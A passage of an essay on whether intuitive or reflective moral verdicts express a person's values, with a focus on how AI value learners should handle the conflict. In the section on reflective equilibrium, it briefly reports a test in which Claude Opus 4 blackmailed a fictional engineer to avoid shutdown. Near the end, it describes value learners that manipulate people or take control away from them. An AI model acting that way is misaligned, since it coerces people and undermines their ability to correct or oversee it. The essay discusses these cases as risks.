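Newman and colleagues think this happens because people believe that everyone's true self is good. If an attitude seems good to them, they assign it to the person's true self and count it as one of the person's values. The team tested this in five experiments that also covered happiness, weakness of will, and praise and blame. In the last one, directly changing what participants believed about a person's true self also changed how they applied these concepts. According to Strohminger and colleagues, even misanthropes believe that the true self is good, and the only manipulation known to remove this belief was telling participants outright that someone's true self was bad.

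What seems good depends on who is judging. Newman, Knobe and Paul Bloom described a man whose feelings about homosexuality conflict with his reflective belief. In one version, he feels a strong distaste for gay people but concludes on reflection that homosexuality is acceptable. In the other, he wants to sleep with men but concludes on reflection that homosexuality is wrong. Liberals tended to say that the reflective belief belonged to his true self only in the first version, and conservatives only in the second. So both groups sometimes sided with reflection and sometimes with feeling.

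In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman repeated two related studies by the same team with 803 Americans. In the first, participants read about people who had changed for better or worse, and said whether the true self or a more superficial self was responsible. With the effects of other factors in the analysis set aside, the moral direction of the change accounted for 20 per cent of the variation in their answers, compared with 39 per cent in the original. In the second, participants gave more credit to the true self when a change fitted their own politics. This effect was 35 per cent, compared with 4 per cent in the original. These figures are too far apart to put much trust in either, but the effect was in the same direction both times.

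The belief in a good true self also affects how people see relatives who are ill. Strohminger and colleagues report that families think patients with frontotemporal dementia have changed more deeply than patients with Alzheimer's, who lose their memories. In Mendez's study, patients with frontotemporal dementia were unusually willing to push the man off the footbridge. Their families might well say that this willingness came from the disease and was not the patients' own, and many of us would agree, though we might be less ready to do so if the disease had made a callous man kind.

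### Gut feelings and authenticity

When nothing moral is at stake, Americans often associate the true self with intuition. Oktar and Lombrozo (2022), in *Deciding to be authentic*, gave 555 people a story about Sarah, whose gut favours one option and whose analysis favours the other. In the hiring version, she feels certain that Riley will succeed, but her scoring system gives Riley 35 per cent and Jessie 65. Half the participants learned that she followed her gut and half that she followed her analysis. She had done the analysis in both cases, so participants could not be penalising her merely for stopping to think.

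Participants thought Sarah's choice reflected her true self much more when she followed her gut. The difference was large for choices such as romantic partners and party playlists, and much smaller for investments and medical treatments. In an earlier experiment with 654 people, participants thought one should rely more on intuition for the kinds of choice that showed a larger difference (*r* = 0.80, though across only 12 kinds of choice). Later experiments suggested that concern for authenticity was partly a cause of this preference for intuition. When the researchers made authenticity seem more important, participants recommended relying more on intuition and less on expert advice.

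Not everyone associates the true self with intuition. *True to which self?* links how worthwhile people find self-restraint to whether they usually rely on reason or on feelings. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Authentic Self Through Intuitive and Deliberative Modes of Choice*, ran three experiments in China, with 151, 256 and 124 participants, and found the opposite of the American result. In the second, people chose a romantic partner from four profiles on a dating app. One group had 10 seconds to answer, and the other had to wait 34 seconds before answering. The slower group rated their choices as truer to themselves (6.03 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.71). In the third, about choices such as films and holiday destinations, the corresponding ratings were 6.30 and 5.63.

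Hu and colleagues suggest that people in China see the true self as more bound up with relationships and circumstances, which take thought to get right. But they tested no Westerners, and their method differed from Oktar and Lombrozo's. People given 10 seconds to choose a partner may feel that the choice isn't really theirs because they were rushed, whereas Sarah had plenty of time. The first Chinese experiment used instructions instead of a time limit, but participants told to deliberate did not report deliberating more than those given no instructions. The results are a good reason not to assume that the American pattern is universal, but they are weak support for a theory about Eastern and Western selves.

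### When one side is wrong

Mara's conflict is about killing, and moral stakes change what people say. *The Head, Heart, and Soul* reports four experiments with 3,399 American adults on whether people think the gut or deliberate thought reveals a person's authentic preference. About 1,200 people took part in the first experiment, according to *Supplemental Online Materials (SOM) for The Head, Heart, and Soul*. They read about morally neutral choices, such as whether to buy a sandwich, and choices with one bad option, such as whether to steal a sandwich. Sometimes the gut favoured acting and the head opposed it, and sometimes the reverse. Participants who thought there was an authentic preference also said what revealed it. The remaining answers mostly cited what was right.

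| Situation | Gut revealed it | Head revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral choice | 54.5% | 42.5% |
| Gut favoured the bad act | 14.6% | 51.2% |
| Head favoured the bad act | 45.9% | 14.7% |

The difference between gut instinct and careful thought in the neutral cases was not statistically significant. In the moral cases, people treated whichever of the two opposed the bad act as the person's own. Yet few seem to realise they do this. When the researchers asked 200 other people what reveals a person's authentic preference in moral decisions generally, 56 per cent chose gut instinct, 30 per cent chose careful thought, and only 11.5 per cent chose whatever is good or right.

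Part of this pattern has an innocent explanation. Most people do not want to steal, so if all we know about someone is that he is tempted to, it is reasonable to guess that he would rather not. But this cannot easily explain why liberals and conservatives disagree about the same man's beliefs and desires, unless the two groups also have different ideas of what most people want. Lee and Feldman measured what participants thought was socially normal and found that, in the political cases, it correlated only weakly to moderately (0.10 to 0.30) with their judgments about the true self.

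### Asking for Mara's real view

These findings are a problem for anyone who has to decide what Mara really values, such as a relative acting for her in hospital. If the relative thinks pushing the man is monstrous, he will probably say that Mara's horror showed who she is and that an hour of clever argument led her away from her real values. If he is a utilitarian, he will probably say that she found her real view once she had calmed down. In either case he would sincerely believe he was describing Mara's values, but he might be describing his own.

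If people are right to assume that everyone's true self is good, Huck's sympathy may represent him because it responds to something that matters. But then nobody could identify Mara's real verdict without first knowing whether pushing the man is wrong. That is the question that led her to ask which verdict was her own, so asking would not help her answer it, and it would not help other people who disagree about the answer.

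Asking Mara avoids some of these problems but not all. In the first *Head, Heart, and Soul* experiment, the difference between neutral and bad acts was larger when participants judged their own authentic preferences than when they judged other people's. This may not be a mistake, since a person's moral convictions are among the things she values. But it means that if Mara now believes pushing is permissible, she may be too quick to describe her horror as foreign to her. Noah Millman, quoted in The Dish's *The True Self* (2011), makes a similar point about Mark Pierpont, a follower of the "ex-gay" movement whom Knobe had used as an example. Millman thinks the real Pierpont was the one in conflict between his desires and his religious convictions, because "they both come from him", though observers might argue over which of the two was the real him.

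An observer can at least reverse the case to check whether his own moral views are influencing his answer. Suppose that another woman, Nora, immediately judged that she should push the man, then concluded after an hour's thought that it would be wrong. If the relative says that reflection revealed Mara's real values, he should be willing to say the same about Nora. If he thinks that reflection led Nora away from her real values, he needs to point to some difference between the two women other than his agreement with Mara's second verdict and not with Nora's.

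## What a value learner should do with the two verdicts

A relative guessing what Mara values can rely on years of knowing her and on what people generally take for granted about one another, but a value learner has only its data and its designers' assumptions. Even if its data include both of Mara's verdicts on the footbridge, there is a mathematical reason to doubt that more observations of her would eventually show which verdict expresses her values.

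### Why more data would not decide

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a system that tries to work out what a person values by observing what she does. They describe the person in three parts:

- Her reward function, *R*, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much she values it.
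- Her planner, *p*, turns a reward function into behaviour. It contains all her skill, biases and mistakes.
- Her policy, *π*, is what she would actually do in every situation.

A planner *p* and a reward function *R* are compatible with her policy *π* if *p*(*R*) = *π*. The system can observe only *π*, and Armstrong and Mindermann make its task as easy as possible by assuming it already knows *π* completely. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce *π* whatever reward function it is given. So a woman who never pushes anyone off a bridge might value doing so above everything else and be very bad at getting what she wants.

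The natural reply is that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, which is a standard way of making Occam's razor precise. By this measure, three absurd explanations of Mara are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- She values nothing, and her planner simply produces her behaviour.
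- She is perfectly rational, and all she values is doing exactly what she does.
- She always does what she values least, and she disvalues everything she does.

The absurd pairs are nearly as simple as a compatible pair can be. Feeding a compatible pair's reward function into its planner gives *π* in one short step, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than *π* itself. Each absurd pair takes only a few short steps to build from *π*, so it is close to that minimum.

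Every realistic explanation of a person's behaviour also has a counterpart that reverses all her values and the way she pursues them. The two reversals cancel out, so her behaviour is the same, and they add almost nothing to the length of the program. We therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish a mother who loves her children from one who hates them and always acts against her own values.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that realistic explanations are more complex than the absurd ones. A realistic explanation would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Their results assume a "reasonable" programming language, since a language could be designed to give the realistic pair a one-character name. But the mirror images do not depend on the conjecture, and they are enough to show that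 simplicity alone cannot identify the right explanation.

People manage to work out what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share "normative assumptions", not learned from observation, about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The designers of a value learner would have to build in similar assumptions.

The weak assumption that people do not hate everything they do is enough to rule out the absurd explanations of Mara's verdicts, but it leaves at least two sensible ones. Perhaps she values the man's right not to be used, and her hour of thought was a rationalisation. Or perhaps she values saving as many lives as possible, and her first answer was noise. Both explanations fit her answering "wrong" and then, an hour later, "permissible", and both would still fit if she changed her answer in the same way on a thousand more dilemmas. To choose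 between them, the designers need an assumption about whether reflection brings people closer to their values, and that is far more contentious than the first assumption.

It might help to know how the person reached each verdict. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who decides to call rather than fold. She might want the money and think her hand is probably the best. Or she might want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and think from his confident manner that he will. She calls either way, but anyone who could read the procedure she followed, and knew what each part of it stood for, could tell the difference. In Mara's case, even a complete account of the procedure might not be enough. It could show that her first verdict came from an aversion to force and her second from counting lives, but the designers would still have to decide which of these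 was a value and which was an error.

### The assumptions that language models make

A system that learns from ambiguous data still has to make predictions, so it will favour one explanation of the data even if its designers never chose one. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested which explanations large language models favour. Drawing on Frankfurt's account of desires about desires, they distinguish deep values, such as justice, from shallow preferences, such as a liking for formal language.

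The researchers gave each model a series of choices by an imaginary user. The user might always prefer an option that combined avoiding harm with formal language to one that combined justice with informal language. The model then had to predict the user's choice after the researchers swapped the styles, so that the option that avoided harm was informal and the one that favoured justice was formal. Across nine models from Google, OpenAI and Meta, the predictions followed the user's value only 30 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Telling the models to go by the deeper value raised the figure to 33 per cent, and having them reason step by step lowered it to 25 per cent. The number of choices given to the models made almost no difference.

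The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. It is also unclear what would count as better, because the user's choices fitted both explanations perfectly. Predicting that the user would keep choosing formal language was consistent with all the evidence the models had. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the choice that fits the value is not always reasonable. When they asked people to make similar predictions, 91 per cent of the answers followed the value, but they had told these people which value the user preferred. So the 30 per cent is best understood as a measure of the models' default, which favours the surface feature.

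That default could matter for Mara. Pushing the man involves both personal force and using someone who has not agreed to it. A system given only her verdict that pushing him is wrong might infer that she dislikes shoving, and predict that she would accept dropping him through a trapdoor. The designers could correct this mistake by asking her about the trapdoor, which still uses the man but involves no personal force. No similar case could show whether her first answers are noise or her later ones are rationalisations, because she would give a first answer and a later one to that case too.

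### A model of reliability

Suppose the designers accept that they need an assumption and try to make it explicit. They could treat each of Mara's verdicts as a possibly mistaken report of her values. Let *r*<sub>R</sub> be the probability that her reflective verdict matches her values, and *r*<sub>I</sub> the probability that her intuitive verdict does. Suppose also that the errors in the two verdicts are independent and that, before hearing from her, the designers think she is as likely to value permitting the push as not.

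If she does value permitting it, her reflection was right and her intuition was wrong, which has probability *r*<sub>R</sub>(1 − *r*<sub>I</sub>). If she does not, her reflection was wrong and her intuition was right, which has probability (1 − *r*<sub>R</sub>)*r*<sub>I</sub>. The odds that she values permitting the push are therefore

*r*<sub>R</sub>/(1 − *r*<sub>R</sub>) × (1 − *r*<sub>I</sub>)/*r*<sub>I</sub>.

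| Assumption | *r*<sub>R</sub> | *r*<sub>I</sub> | Probability that she values permitting the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection is more reliable | 0.8 | 0.6 | 73% |
| The intuition is debunked | 0.8 | 0.5 | 80% |
| Reflection is no better than intuition | 0.6 | 0.6 | 50% |
| The reflection is debunked | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |

A reliability of 0.5 represents a complete undercutting defeater, because a verdict that is right half the time is no more informative than a coin toss. Debunking the intuition raises the probability from 73 to 80 per cent, which is what her reflective verdict would support on its own. To raise it further, a debunker would have to show that the intuition is right less than half the time, so that her horror at pushing was evidence that she valued permitting it. Debunking arguments do not normally claim this.

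The result also depends on the starting odds. About 31 per cent of participants in Greene's personal-force study accepted pushing the man by hand. If the designers took this as a rough guide and started from 30 per cent instead of 50, the first row of the table would give 53 per cent instead of 73.

A bigger difficulty is what "reliable" means here. Greene's evidence about personal force bears on whether the intuition is a reliable guide to right and wrong, but the model needs an estimate of how reliably it indicates what Mara values. The designers cannot measure that until they decide what counts as her values. If they define her values as what she would endorse after a year's thought, an hour's thought will probably be a better guide than a first reaction. If they define them as what she could bring herself to do on a real bridge and live with afterwards, her horror may be the better guide.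 A debunking argument can therefore change the formula's reliability inputs only once the designers have chosen a definition.

### When the verdicts are not independent

Mara reached her second verdict partly by consulting her intuitions about the loop and the handrail, so the two verdicts are unlikely to be independent. Let *a* be the probability that both are right. If this and the two reliabilities are the same whichever way her values lie, the odds become

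(*r*<sub>R</sub> − *a*)/(*r*<sub>I</sub> − *a*).

With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, independence makes *a* equal to 0.48, and the formula gives 73 per cent as before. If the verdicts tend to be right on the same occasions, so that *a* is 0.55, the figure rises to 83 per cent. At the highest possible value of *a*, 0.6, her reflection is right whenever her intuition is, so when they disagree the intuition must be wrong. At the lowest possible value, 0.4, the figure falls to 67 per cent. So the more often the verdicts are right together, the more reason she has to trust the more reliable one when they conflict, although their agreement is then weaker evidence that they are right.

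Dependence can also work against the debunker. If Mara's reasoning relied on her intuitions, an argument that discredits them should also lower our confidence in the reasoning, and could leave the designers less sure of her reflective verdict than they were before. Suppose that debunking reduces the reliability of her intuition from 0.6 to 0.5 and that of her reflection from 0.8 to 0.65. If we treat the remaining errors as independent, the probability that she values permitting the push falls from 73 per cent to 65 per cent.

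### Values that change

The model also assumes that Mara's values stayed the same throughout the hour. If she changed her mind about what matters, each verdict could have been right when she gave it.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied how often this kind of problem arises. They asked people to choose which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, including how many years of life they would gain, how long they had waited and whether they had dependent children. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to five sessions over about two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. Among the 404 people who gave usable answers in at least three sessions, answers to a repeated pair changed between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the pair.

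People were less consistent when a case involved more trade-offs and when they took more features into account. Those who took longer to answer were also slightly less consistent. This is a reason not to assume that a slow answer is settled, though it does not show that deliberation caused the inconsistency, because people may have spent longer on cases they found difficult.

Some participants used fewer features as the study went on. They might have worked out what they really cared about, which would favour their later answers, or they might have got tired and stopped reading the other features, which would favour their earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone do not show why someone changed, so researchers also need to ask people for their reasons. Models trained on the least stable participants made errors 5 to 16 percentage points more often than models trained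 on the most stable ones.

Asking for reasons would probably help identify tired participants, but it would not fully solve the problem. The choice-blindness experiments showed that people can sincerely explain an answer they never gave. A participant who simplified her choices out of boredom might later describe this as a discovery about what matters.

### Learning the intuitive verdict

The designers could count Mara's first answers. These are easy to collect by the thousand, and if Railton is right, they may also draw on experience that she cannot put into words. Many existing systems learn from something close to first answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's responses, and developers train the model to produce responses that people would prefer. Unless the developers make people stop and think, they will mostly collect quick reactions.

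A system that learns Mara's first answers will also learn the effects of wording and order on them. If it always asks about the footbridge before the switch, it may conclude that she objects more strongly to turning the trolley than her answers in the other order would suggest. The designers can reduce this problem by randomizing the order and wording and recording how much her answers vary. The system would then give less weight to a verdict that changed with the wording.

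Mara is harder to protect from a questioner that gains from a particular answer. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. In a second appendix, they show that a system trying to satisfy someone's values can expect to do better by changing her behaviour, even if it thinks the new behaviour probably doesn't reflect what she values. This holds if there is even a small chance that the new behaviour expresses her values, the new values are very easy to satisfy, and satisfying them conflicts little with satisfying her old ones. For instance, a system that found it easier to serve a person who never objected to being used could ask Mara questions that made such objections seem silly.

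Language models can add framing effects if designers use them to predict or stand in for human judgments. Oh and Demberg (*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, 2025) found that models' answers to moral questions were highly sensitive to trivial details, such as whether the options were labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that some earlier findings about models' moral views are untenable. *A moral Turing test* reports that framing can move models' moral reasoning away from utilitarian standards, as it does with people, and that the effect may be even stronger in GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old.

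Removing such effects from a model requires judgment as well as technical work. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that anyone who corrects a model's cognitive biases has to decide which ones, if any, it should keep. Whether a bias works well in practice is a useful test for estimates of distance or price, but in ethics people disagree about what working well would be. One example is omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful acts more severely than equally harmful failures to act. *OMIT the Action*, a 2026 paper on measuring this bias in language models, acknowledges in its subtitle that philosophers disagree about it. A consequentialist would want to correct it, whereas many deontologists would say that the distinction between doing and allowing harm is part of morality. A designer who removed it from a model of Mara would be taking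 a side on the footbridge case. By contrast, nobody thinks that an option's label should affect a moral verdict, so designers can safely correct that effect.

### Learning the reflective verdict

If the designers count Mara's considered answers instead, they have to decide how long she reflects, which arguments she hears, and who presents them.

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that prompts people to reflect before it learns from them. It works roughly as follows:

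1. The system groups examples of an AI agent's behaviour by similarity and picks a typical example from each group.
2. The person says whether each example fits a value such as respect, and explains why.
3. A language model guesses which features the person is relying on and suggests others that she might consider.
4. The person responds. If she has changed her mind, she can go through the examples again.
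5. The system then asks about the example whose classification is most uncertain.
6. A language model uses the whole conversation to predict her judgments of new examples.

In the first study, 21 people judged whether a simulated agent that picked apples near other agents' orchards was behaving respectfully. The system predicted their judgments with 68 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for a version that collected examples and explanations but had no reflective dialogue. In the second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should put at risk, and the figures were 65 and 53 per cent. The improvement in the second study is much less certain, with a plausible range of 4 to 27 percentage points. The dialogues took an average of 16 minutes in the first study and 18 in the second.

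These results suggest that a short conversation can help a system predict what people will say, but they do not show that it predicts what people value. Participants labelled the test cases after the dialogue, so the study measured success against their judgments after reflection. If the conversation had led someone away from her values, a system that predicted her new judgments would have scored just as well. Several participants also changed their definition of respect in response to the system's suggestions. Blair and her colleagues see this as a benefit, because they think people construct their preferences in new situations rather than simply reporting them. But if people construct their preferences during the conversation, whoever designs it has some influence over those preferences.

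The predictions also improved without reflection. In the car study, an ordinary neural network trained on 30 of a person's own judgments reached 79 per cent, although the dialogue system had used only six examples. Some people still could not explain their answers. One said they had relied on "first instinct" or "vibes" for several difficult cases.

A more ambitious proposal is to apply reflective equilibrium to language models. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, argues that developers already do something similar. A model acquires many conflicting moral judgments from its training text (one of his examples is that pushing a person off a bridge is wrong). Developers then filter and correct these judgments, in some cases guided by a written set of principles, or constitution. He thinks the main thing missing is revision in the other direction, since the model's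 verdicts do not change the constitutions he describes.

Brophy offers an argument but no experiments. A system that follows the method will sometimes face a choice between two stable sets of views, as Mara did, and developers will have to decide who makes it. Letting a model revise its principles is also risky. Brophy cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down, as evidence that alignment needs deeper moral foundations. But if a model under that sort of pressure could also revise its principles, it might revise the ones that forbid blackmail. It would be safer for people to make the revisions, using the model's judgments as one source of evidence.

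### Extrapolating much further

Coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, is the extreme version of learning reflective verdicts. Under this proposal, a powerful AI system would act on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The system would predict the results of this reflection, so nobody would have to do it. It would act only where different people's extrapolated wishes agreed.

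The proposal is appealing because it does not tie the future to people's present mistakes. If a society that accepted slavery had built a system to serve its immediate preferences, the system might have preserved slavery. Moral realists have a particular reason to want a system that can help people discover moral truths.

Under the proposal, however, a system could act against a conviction that Mara still feels, based on reasoning she has never done. Suppose it predicts that after 500 years of study she would find nothing wrong with pushing the man. She cannot check the prediction and may not even understand the reasoning. If the result horrifies her, she cannot tell whether the system has gone wrong or she has simply not finished reflecting.

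Critics of idealization would add that there may be many improved versions of Mara who disagree with one another. The requirement that extrapolated wishes agree gives some protection. If a system applied it to her possible selves as well as to different people, it would not act in the footbridge case when those selves disagreed. But this makes the proposal least useful in the cases where the designers most need an answer.

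### Combining the two verdicts

Armstrong has since outlined a way to combine a person's conflicting judgments without extrapolating so far. He starts with partial preferences, his term for comparisons a person makes in her mind between two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. Each is weighted by how strongly she feels about it. She also has meta-preferences, or preferences about her preferences, such as a wish to be more generous. A system would identify all of these, use the meta-preferences to adjust the weights of the others, and add up the results to get a single measure of what she wants.

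This approach avoids the result about simplicity by looking for values in the person's thinking as well as in her behaviour. Armstrong acknowledges that identifying values with these mental comparisons is itself a normative assumption.

Suppose Mara's concern for the net saving of four lives has a weight of 4, and her horror at pushing the man has a weight of 6, half of it due to personal force and half to his lack of consent. The total is 4 − 6 = −2, so the system concludes that she is against pushing him. But she also has a meta-preference that her moral judgments should not depend on personal force. If the system removes that half of the horror, the total is 4 − 3 = 1, and it concludes that she is in favour. Now suppose she also wants to remain the sort of person who could never use someone lightly, and this raises the weight of his lack of consent by half. The total becomes 4 − 4.5 =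 −0.5, and the system again concludes that she is against pushing him.

Anyone could dispute these numbers, and small changes to them reverse the answer. Armstrong accepts that parts of his method are arbitrary, but he hopes that different reasonable versions of it will all lead to adequate results, even if none is ideal. That is plausible when a person's preferences leave room for compromise. In one of his examples, an altruist with murderous tendencies could combine charity work with aggressive online gaming. But Mara either pushes the man or does not, so a small error in the weights could lead a system to the wrong conclusion about what she wants done.

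The method also affects what counts as evidence before any weighing begins. People can be led to endorse almost anything in the right circumstances, so Armstrong wants to rely mainly on questions they can answer without entering an unusual state of mind or following a long chain of reasoning. Mara's first verdict meets this condition better than her second. But he would also give less weight to preferences about extreme and unfamiliar situations, which would reduce the influence of both her footbridge verdicts. Her reflective verdict could regain some influence through her meta-preferences, for instance if she wants her judgments to be consistent.

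One objection is that some people have terrible meta-preferences. Someone might want to be less moved by the suffering of outsiders, as Himmler did, and a system that used this wish to adjust his other preferences would suppress his pity. Armstrong proposes giving the lower-level preferences more weight in such cases. That may produce a better result, but the system then needs a way to identify terrible meta-preferences, and its designers would probably rely on their own moral views. People in the true-self experiments made the same mistake when they were asked what someone else really valued.

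Armstrong thought the plan had a 10 per cent chance, or somewhat more, of leading to safe AI. He was much more confident that some of its ideas would be useful elsewhere.

### Keeping the conflict open

When the two verdicts conflict, a value learner can keep both explanations in mind without choosing a verdict right away. It can ask Mara when the difference matters and, in the meantime, avoid actions that would be very bad under either explanation.

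The system should ask if the expected loss from asking is smaller than the expected loss from acting on its best guess. Suppose it drafts Mara's votes on a hospital committee and gives a probability of 73 per cent to her valuing a rule like the numbers principle. The loss is 10 if it votes for the rule when she is really against it, and 4 if it votes against the rule when she is really for it. The expected loss is therefore 0.27 × 10 = 2.7 for voting for the rule and 0.73 × 4 ≈ 2.9 for voting against it. If it can get a clear answer from her at a loss of 1, it should ask. If the delay would harm patients and raise the loss from asking to 5, it should vote for the rule, which is only slightly better than voting against it.

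This kind of calculation shows why it can make sense to leave a conflict unresolved even when one verdict is more likely to be hers. But the system needs estimates of how bad each mistake would be, and these are partly moral. Mara's answer is also useful only if it gives the system new information, and she may just repeat her first verdict if she is asked in a hurry, or her second if she has an hour.

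Caution is not always neutral, either. A system that does nothing whenever it is unsure would never push the man, so in the footbridge case it would always follow Mara's intuitive verdict. It would also not throw the switch if it had any doubt that her verdicts permit this, even though both do. Designers who treat inaction as the safe choice are building in something close to omission bias. This may be reasonable, since a failure to act is usually easier to correct than an irreversible act, and a system that is mistaken about someone's values can do more damage by acting on them. But deaths that occur while a system waits for an answer are also irreversible, so designers should compare the harm from delay with the harm from error in each area where they use the system.

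Uncertainty about Mara's values does not guarantee that the system will defer to her. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an earlier argument that a robot serving an irrational person should not always obey her. They warn that a robot that best served her preferences would take control away from her. If a system became confident that Mara's objections were noise, it would have little reason to ask about them. The designers could prevent this by giving her a right to refuse that does not depend on the system's estimate of her reliability, though this would sometimes let her make mistakes.

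Of the four policies, this one seems the best starting point when the stakes are high and there is time to ask, because the designers do not have to decide in advance whether reflection reveals or distorts people's values. It still needs a rule for emergencies, which Mara could help choose beforehand. For example, she could say that the system should follow her considered view about diverting threats but never use force on someone without her explicit approval. Her instructions might be poorly thought out or influenced by how the system asked for them, but she could at least read them, compare them with how she feels about particular cases, and change them later.

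When the system asks Mara about the conflict, it could show her both verdicts in her own words, tell her that the order of the cases may have affected them, and ask about cases that separate her possible reasons, such as the trapdoor and the surgeon who operates by remote control. *A moral Turing test* found that people agreed more with moral justifications they believed came from humans, regardless of who wrote them, so the system should also tell her which arguments came from a machine. It should let her answer that she is still torn, because a system that could record only "permissible" or "wrong" would store whichever answer she gave last and treat the conflict as resolved.
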